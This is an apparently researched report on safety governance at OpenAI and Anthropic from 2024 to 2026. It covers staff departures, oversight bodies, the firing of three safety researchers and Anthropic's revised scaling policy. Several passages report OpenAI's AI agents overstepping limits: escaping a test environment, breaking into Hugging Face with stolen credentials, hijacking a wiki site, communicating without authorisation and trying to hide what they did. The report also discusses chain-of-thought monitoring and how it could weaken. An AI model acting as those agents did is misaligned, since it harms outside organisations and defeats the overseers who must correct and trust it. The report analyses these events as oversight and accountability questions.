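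### Miles Brundage and the limits on publishing

Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024 after more than six years, described a less dramatic restriction. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on "AGI readiness", or how prepared the company and the world were for AI that could match people at most intellectual work. His teams had started OpenAI's programme of tests by outside experts and produced its early system cards, its published reports on the risks of new models.

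In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving. He found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be believed when he told governments that AI was advancing quickly, a claim people often dismiss as hype when it comes from the industry. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

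Fortune (2024) summarised his complaint as increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say. He put it more mildly himself, saying that it was reasonable for a company to have some limits and that he had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but that "for me the constraints have become too much". Unlike Gebru, he didn't describe an order to withdraw a particular paper. A review can hold back research without such an order if every reviewer asks for a reasonable change and the author runs out of time or patience. This is difficult to prove from outside because no one has refused to let the research be published.

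Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He still encouraged people to work there, especially on safety and security.

OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team when he left. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Rosie Campbell, a team member who also left, testified at the 2026 trial that staff could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

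Brundage planned to continue his research at a nonprofit. OpenAI offered the new project money and early access to its models, and assured him that it would not review the results before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might make his work less independent or make it look that way.

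## OpenAI, 2025 to 2026: reorganised safety teams and three dismissals

OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety staff after the departures of 2024. In the first seven months of 2026 it closed another team, lost its head of safety systems and placed its safety teams under a research executive. Around the end of September it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside experts, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

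### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the version from April 2025, staff test major new models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks and in AI research itself. They write up the results and, if a model reaches a danger threshold, the safeguards they propose. The main decision-makers and overseers are:

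| Body | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI staff | Reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends what to do |
| Chief executive | Sam Altman, or someone he appoints | Decides whether to release the model |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, with Zico Kolter as chair | Can delay or halt a release |
| Mission Advisory Council | Unclear | Unclear |

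Little is publicly known about the Mission Advisory Council. The three dismissed researchers addressed a letter to it and the two safety bodies, and wrote that all three bodies were responsible for overseeing safety.

The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that the framework does not name the group's members, so outsiders can't tell how many also work on the models under review.

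The Safety and Security Committee has much stronger powers, but at first it was barely separate from management. Its original members were Altman, three other directors and a group of executives that included the heads of several safety teams, according to *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (IT Brew, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), and Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

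The committee gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its structure so that it could raise money more easily. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the change. Kolter's oversight was a key part of those agreements, according to Fortune (2025), which carried an Associated Press interview with him. Kolter said his committee dealt with the whole range of safety problems, not only threats to human existence, and could ask the company to delay a model until a problem was fixed. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

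This secrecy makes the committee hard to judge. The committee may have little influence, or managers may fix problems early because they know it could stop them. It also depends on managers for most of its information. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, questioned whether a handful of part-time directors could do the work. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, repeats this objection and notes that the Foundation must give the committee proper staff and resources.

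### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to the Foundation, he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government on testing advanced models.

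In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He gave two main reasons. The first is that AI systems may soon do AI research without people, so that each improvement speeds up the next. The second is that companies train AI agents to maximise reward, which may teach the agents to resist human control and hide what they have done. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

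He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. This standard is sensible, but outsiders cannot apply it to a committee whose proceedings are confidential.

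Christiano can assess technical evidence himself, which should make it harder for managers to present a weak safeguard as a strong one. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, links his arrival to the scrutiny OpenAI faced after its agents broke into outside computer systems.

The appointment also met a legal deadline. OpenAI's agreement with California gave the Foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company, and *OpenAI Report Card* calculates that Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not sit on both boards. The other nine also oversee the company, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. The agreements require directors to put safety ahead of financial considerations,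 but this may be difficult for directors who also approve the company's sales forecasts. The committee had four members in late 2025. If the other three stayed, Kolter and Christiano could not outvote them.

### Safety teams move under a research executive

The first reorganisation of 2026 was small. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam, the safety researcher who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter, had led the team since September 2024. Its task was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AI as capable as people benefits all of humanity. The team had no known role in approving releases, so its closure probably had little direct effect on products.

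OpenAI made a larger change to its safety teams in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, summarised a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head.

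Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. His work covered alignment, training methods that reward a model for following written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, all of which are closer to safety than to ethics. He is probably who people mean when they say that OpenAI's "head of ethics" left, although he did not have that title.

In August the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could help cause catastrophes. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained. Both accounts could describe the same change if OpenAI kept the team's name but moved most of its people, or kept its people but removed its separate management. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the disputed report as settled by listing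 Preparedness among four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. OpenAI could clear this up by saying who leads the team and how many people it had in June and in August.

The answer matters because the decision to release a model starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If the testers have less time or fewer chips, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee have less evidence for their decisions, even though they keep all their powers.

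These changes were not mass layoffs. What changed was mainly the reporting line, which now ran from the safety teams through Glaese.

### The case for and against merging safety with research

The best argument for the merger is that a model's safety depends heavily on choices that researchers make while training it. A current problem at OpenAI illustrates this. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and staff or another AI system can read it for signs of cheating or harmful plans. But some designs may make a model more capable while leaving less of its reasoning readable. A safety researcher who works beside the designers can object to such a design in the first week, while one in a separate department may not learn of it until the final review, when the company has already used months of computing power on it.

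A joint executive can also move chips from one kind of work to the other, which nobody on the Superalignment team had the authority to do. Glaese also knows the field, as first author of a 2022 DeepMind paper on training a chatbot called Sparrow to follow rules against harmful and false answers.

The case against the merger starts from the same example. Suppose the new design scores much better on coding tests, and the safety staff want to drop it. If there are two departments, each head argues her side to the chief executive, and the disagreement may reach the board. After a merger, one vice president weighs capability against safety. She is responsible for both, but a competitor's next model will put pressure on her only to improve capability. The chief executive may never hear that anyone objected, and the Safety and Security Committee can't overrule her decision if it doesn't know about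 it.

Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Many Superalignment researchers left after the 2024 reorganisation, but they had other complaints too, so their departures don't prove that the idea is wrong. A merger would be easier to defend if the head of safety systems could send findings to the board's committee without asking the research executive first. The researchers could then work closely with the designers and still have a route to the committee when they lost an argument.

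### The break-in at Hugging Face

Later in July, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI's agents also hacked into other companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

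OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. The two organisations published a detailed report in late August on the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour, and described their investigation as brief. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), it lasted six days, and critics complained that the time and access OpenAI allowed METR were too limited.

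The company was slower to report some other incidents. Its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and OpenAI reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers found out. By early October it had warned more than 100 organisations about activity by its agents. OpenAI conceded that it needed clearer disclosure standards. Altman promised on 12 September to expand access for outside evaluators, as Anthropic had just done.

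The break-in also led staff to organise. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. Signing the letter was probably not a serious offence in itself, because so many OpenAI employees signed it and Altman publicly supported a slowdown in September.

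### The three researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang all worked on safety before they joined OpenAI. In 2025 they started a paper together, with co-authors from across the industry. It argued that chains of thought gave people a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI. Their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes what each of them did at the company.

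Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he studied how well people can monitor chains of thought, and tried to find out why this had become harder with Astra, the company's newest group of models. He also co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy. During the Hugging Face investigation he was the technical point of contact for METR, so part of his job was to give outsiders information.

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, and one of the first people to notice that models could detect when they were being tested. At OpenAI he evaluated models for signs of misalignment and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which required him to discuss the subject with OpenAI's competitors and outside experts.

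Wang had interned at OpenAI in 2019 and had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped lead its programme of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and said that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Each of them posted an account a week later. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR reported what they said:

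| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked trade secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access and failed to remove it |

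Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He received nothing in writing and no details of what he had said to METR or when. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns.

The letter gives more detail about Wang. An executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. By her account, she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

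The three also answered rumours, denying that they were the source of a 1 September article in The Information about a supposed new technique in the Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their own work on limits for such designs. They also mentioned an allegation about a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

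OpenAI responded on 9 October. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said its investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that each case involved more than one violation and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It has not said what the information was, but Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

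### Weighing the accounts

OpenAI may well have had a real complaint. A company that trains advanced models has good reasons to protect the design of its systems from foreign governments as well as competitors, and a leak can do harm even when it is well intended. The researchers also concede in their letter that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Korbak may have followed the rules as he understood them and still shared something that a manager thought he should not have.

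But that possibility also weakens OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear. If the company was still writing the rules during the investigation, an employee who got one wrong would ordinarily deserve to be corrected before being dismissed. OpenAI could help clarify this by showing the researchers which rule each of them broke, when that rule took effect and when they learned of it.

OpenAI has also been vague about whether it objected to the work with METR. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an evaluator. This suggests that the work was at least part of its complaint, which fits what Korbak says he heard.

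Balesni's case depends partly on what his superiors knew. The letter says that he coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He identifies these people only in general terms, but they could confirm or deny this. If they supported the work, OpenAI dismissed him for the way he carried out a task it had encouraged.

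Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her requests to IT and her use of the inbox should have left records. One accidental click could hardly amount to a pattern of misconduct, so either OpenAI has further allegations that it did not mention when it dismissed her, or its description exaggerates what she did.

Companies often refuse to discuss why they dismissed someone, to protect the person's privacy and avoid a lawsuit. Here, a full explanation might also reveal the information OpenAI wants to protect. OpenAI could still give the researchers its reasons privately in writing, or ask someone outside management to check them. Google didn't use an outside arbiter when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, and OpenAI apparently didn't when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. In all these cases the company accused a critic or safety researcher of mishandling files, and the public had to take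 one side's word or the other's.

Unexplained dismissals can affect safety work even if they were justified. Wang thought the message to the remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next". Suppose an OpenAI engineer gets a question from METR about a failed safety test. In August she might have answered within an hour. In October she asks her manager, who asks a lawyer, who wants to see the test first. If the investigation lasts six days, the answer may come too late.

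### The letter's requests and OpenAI's agreement

The researchers published their letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and wanted Altman to keep his September commitment to give evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR.

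They also asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. They wrote that no company should go ahead with developments that further reduce this ability as long as the industry relies on monitoring for safety. They quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called the ability fragile and said it was getting worse.

Finally, they asked for an open culture between OpenAI's safety researchers and those outside. They wanted the company to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns and to set out clearly how employees may work with external organisations.

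An unnamed OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" supported the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI's public statement repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

OpenAI gives up very little through this agreement until it has to act on it. Written rules for working with outsiders would be easy to produce and would remove much of the uncertainty that the dismissals caused. Lasting access for evaluators is harder to grant, because they would see problems that the company might prefer to announce later or not at all. The request about monitoring could be the hardest to meet, because OpenAI would have to give up a more capable design if its reasoning was harder to read, perhaps while a competitor went ahead. That is presumably why Balesni wanted several companies to make the commitment together.

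The researchers had addressed their letter to the board's committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The replies that became public came from the company and its research leadership, whose decision the letter challenged.

### Reactions and legal action

Politicians and campaigners responded before the researchers had given their side. Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, wrote on 1 October that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and that he would demand transparency. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted the dismissals with Altman's calls for slower development. Their suspicion was understandable, but no one outside OpenAI yet knew what the three had shared.

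Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, withheld judgement on the dismissals but doubted that any law protected disclosures to a private safety organisation. Most employment in California is at-will, so OpenAI did not need to prove misconduct to dismiss the employees.

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI by late October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the dispute as unresolved on 23 October, with both sides repeating their positions. They could still sue, since employees often have months or years to do so.

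Government investigations were under way at the same time, but they concerned the conduct of OpenAI's agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to the company in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic. These investigators can require a company to produce records that METR could see only by invitation. They might also learn about the dismissals if the messages between Korbak and METR prove relevant to their inquiries.

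### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same period, after three and a half years there in which he led the safety reports for 12 launches. He explained his decision in The Atlantic on 3 October, in an essay that The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises. He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

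Robinson criticises companies' practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then fixing it. OpenAI's leaders had defended learning from real systems in their 2024 reply to Jan Leike. This method depends on failures, so a company that relies on it will keep having them. With a chatbot, most failures are bad answers, and the company can correct the model before it does much harm. Autonomous agents can act for hours without supervision and can harm people who never chose to use them. Robinson treats the Hugging Face break-in as typical of the industry's approach. He asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock hospitals out of their computers.

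He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and airports, which assume that people will make mistakes and use several layers of protection so that one mistake does not become a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that agents try to leave a testing environment 10,000 times a day, and that each of three barriers fails once in 100 attempts. If the barriers fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million attempts, or about once every 100 days. If they share a weakness, such as a stolen password that opens all of them, there could be 100 escapes a day. Engineers in these industries therefore spend much of their effort looking for weaknesses their safeguards share.

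Robinson's comparison with aviation and nuclear power is more persuasive as an aim than as a plan. Both industries learned many of their habits from accidents, so they do not show that an industry can become safe without accidents. They also change their machines slowly. An aircraft maker may spend years getting a new airliner approved and then build it for decades, while OpenAI's models change several times a year. Nuclear engineers know fairly well what can go wrong in a reactor, but nobody yet understands advanced AI as well. Robinson accepts this last point, since he also calls for a new science of controlling dangerous autonomous systems.

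David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He argues that new rules and laws will not be enough, since the trouble lies in the companies' culture. But the careful culture of nuclear plants and airlines developed under regulators that can shut a plant or ground an aircraft. In the United States, pilots can also report many of their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, and a federal agency separate from the airlines investigates crashes. OpenAI chose its outside investigators, set the length of their visit and later dismissed the employee who had been their technical contact. Even people who wanted good habits would find them hard to maintain under those conditions.

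OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which is probably true. The News International reports that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model after finding safety problems in testing, and had stopped training its most advanced models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to support stronger legal requirements, including shutdown controls and independent audits. Cancelling a model before release is the kind of caution Robinson recommends. But a company can strengthen its practices after every incident and still be learning by trial and error, so OpenAI's reply does not address his main argument.

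## Anthropic: a responsible scaling officer, an outside trust and staff who left

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has several protections for safety work in its rules and ownership structure. A senior officer must approve decisions about risky models, staff can report breaches of the safety framework anonymously, and an outside trust chooses most of the board. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded the company with several colleagues in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In November it listed its shares on the stock market.

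### The responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has promised since the first version, in September 2023, to appoint a responsible scaling officer to carry out the policy.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the responsible scaling officer approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of their risks. The officer also reviews major contracts, checks whether safety work gets enough resources, receives reports of breaches and decides what unclear parts of the policy mean.

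Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans for the models can go ahead. In most cases, they inform the board and the trust only after deciding, by sending them the report, their decision and the colleagues' criticism.

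The responsible scaling officer has the power to make decisions, which neither Timnit Gebru nor Microsoft's Ethics and Society team ever had, but shares that power with the chief executive. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal.

In its analysis of Anthropic's reporting policy, AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, named Jared Kaplan as the responsible scaling officer. Kaplan is a founder of the company and its chief science officer. Colleagues can't easily ignore someone so senior, and he understands the models he has to judge. But he also helps lead the research that produces them and owns part of the company that sells them. OpenAI created a similar conflict of interest when it put its safety teams under a research executive.

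### How staff can report a breach

Staff who think Anthropic has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. According to AIWI, anonymous reports go through NAVEX, reporting software from an outside company, and the outside organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use it. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices include the responsible scaling officer and at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer.

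Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who made it from retaliation. The board gets an update every quarter. If an investigation confirms a breach that creates a serious safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, and not to hide that such a clause exists, both of which OpenAI's exit agreements had done.

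Anthropic's policy now requires that a report about the responsible scaling officer be able to reach a board member. In the version of the policy AIWI analysed, such reports went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She now chairs the board, so a report could still go to her without breaking the new rule. An employee who suspects the officer would be better protected if the policy guaranteed that a report could reach a director who doesn't work for Anthropic.

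A more important limit is that these rules cover only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that Anthropic handles illegal conduct and other wrongdoing under separate policies, which it had not published. An engineer who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release may be right and still have no breach to report, if the company has tested the model, written the Risk Report and obtained the right approvals. The fewer firm commitments the policy contains, the fewer concerns staff can report through this channel.

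Staff also need information to notice a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because the reports may contain very sensitive information and the company is growing. This is plausible, and 200 readers are still far more than most companies would allow. But managers now decide which employees see the full report.

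### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. This makes it harder for investors to sue the directors for putting safety first. But Anthropic acknowledges in its description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public. It created the Trust to provide that accountability.

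The Trust has five seats. Its members, called trustees, have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold a special class of share that lets them appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong six weeks before the listing, set out who had elected each director. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, described the arrangement after it:

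| Directors in October 2026 | Who elected them | Who elects this seat after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust |
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Ordinary shareholders | The founders, through their majority of votes |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors with preferred shares | The founders, through their majority of votes |

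With one seat empty, the Trust had chosen only three of the six directors, one short of a majority. Under the rules that loops describes, the chief executive breaks a tie on the board. While the seat was empty, Dario Amodei could therefore have won a vote with the support of the other two directors, even if all three of the Trust's directors opposed him.

A special class of shares gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, the seven founders decide by majority how to vote these shares. If they can't form a majority, the shares follow the votes of the other shareholders. People who buy Anthropic's stock therefore have little say over who runs it. This protects the company from investors who want faster releases, but not from founders who want them.

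The board also has a check on the Trust. One of the Trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the Trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The Trust can therefore count on only three seats in a serious conflict with the board, and its majority could depend on the staff. This is an unusual power for employees, though safety staff would be a small minority of the voters, and most employees own shares.

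In October 2026 the Trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Neil Shah, a global health expert, was the chair. The others were Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who had just joined (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of the four had made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

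Trustees without that background depend on what Anthropic tells them. An April 2026 change to the policy helps by guaranteeing them regular briefings and letting them demand an outside review of a Risk Report. They also have to approve the reviewers.

### What the Trust can stop

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust's clearest power to stop a decision about models applies only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its competitors' models are just as dangerous. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, approval from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer is enough.

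The Trust's main power is to replace directors, which is slow. A trustee alarmed by a launch planned for next week would have to persuade the other trustees, remove directors and find new ones. The new directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The trustees would also have to consider whether staff and investors would force his return, as happened with Sam Altman at OpenAI.

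The board also needs only to consult the Trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the directors could remove the Trust's right to approve some Risk Reports. The Trust could then replace them, but again only after the change had been made.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which might protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the listing documents requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The Trust's governing agreement is not public, according to loops, so outsiders can't check how the Trust could be dissolved.

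The stock market will probably test these arrangements. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it loses billions of dollars. Investors can't vote out the board, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would reduce the wealth of the founders and staff and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for chips.

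### The policy revision of February 2026

The first Responsible Scaling Policy worked through conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place, which it called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would stop training or releasing more capable models until they were. Anthropic replaced this system on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, compared the two versions. These are the main differences:

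| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or release a dangerous model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Protection against states stealing a model | A requirement at the next security level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can do a junior AI researcher's job | Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | The threshold no longer exists |
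| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required |
| Public reporting | Separate reports on particular models | Regular reports on the overall risk, and a list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model if the company has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic doesn't. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Both also require good evidence about what competitors are doing in private. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack this evidence, so neither promise is likely to take effect soon.

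Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. One was that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Another was that governments, especially in the United States, had done less than Anthropic hoped. A third was that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody can yet achieve its highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

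Anthropic also found it much harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a trial is finished, more powerful models exist.

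Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a strong incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force the company to pause. There is some evidence that this problem was becoming urgent. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's job, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

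Suppose a tester thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. Under the old rules, she had to help the company decide yes or no, and a yes could cost it months of sales. The new rules let her report the 40% estimate, which Anthropic can publish without having to stop anything. Her report is likely to be more honest, but it has less effect on what the company does.

### Objections to the revision

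Williams and Freund were critical at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking the promise would have been embarrassing and might have brought in regulators. A pause would also have sent governments a powerful warning, since companies don't give up revenue without good reason. Williams and Freund don't expect a report that admits to high risks to have the same effect.

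Williams and Freund eventually came to a more positive view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy contained an exception. In the first version, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened it to include a competitor about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it better for the company to admit this openly than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

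This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it defends the old one less well. Many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did little to correct them while it benefited from the resulting reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, therefore treats the revision as a question of trust. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, was not at the company when it made the original commitments. Researchers may have joined Anthropic partly because of those commitments, and could not have known that the company would later call the commitments a mistake.

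Competition also doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little that was within its own control. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. A guaranteed budget would have given safety researchers something that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team but, according to the team's members, never delivered.

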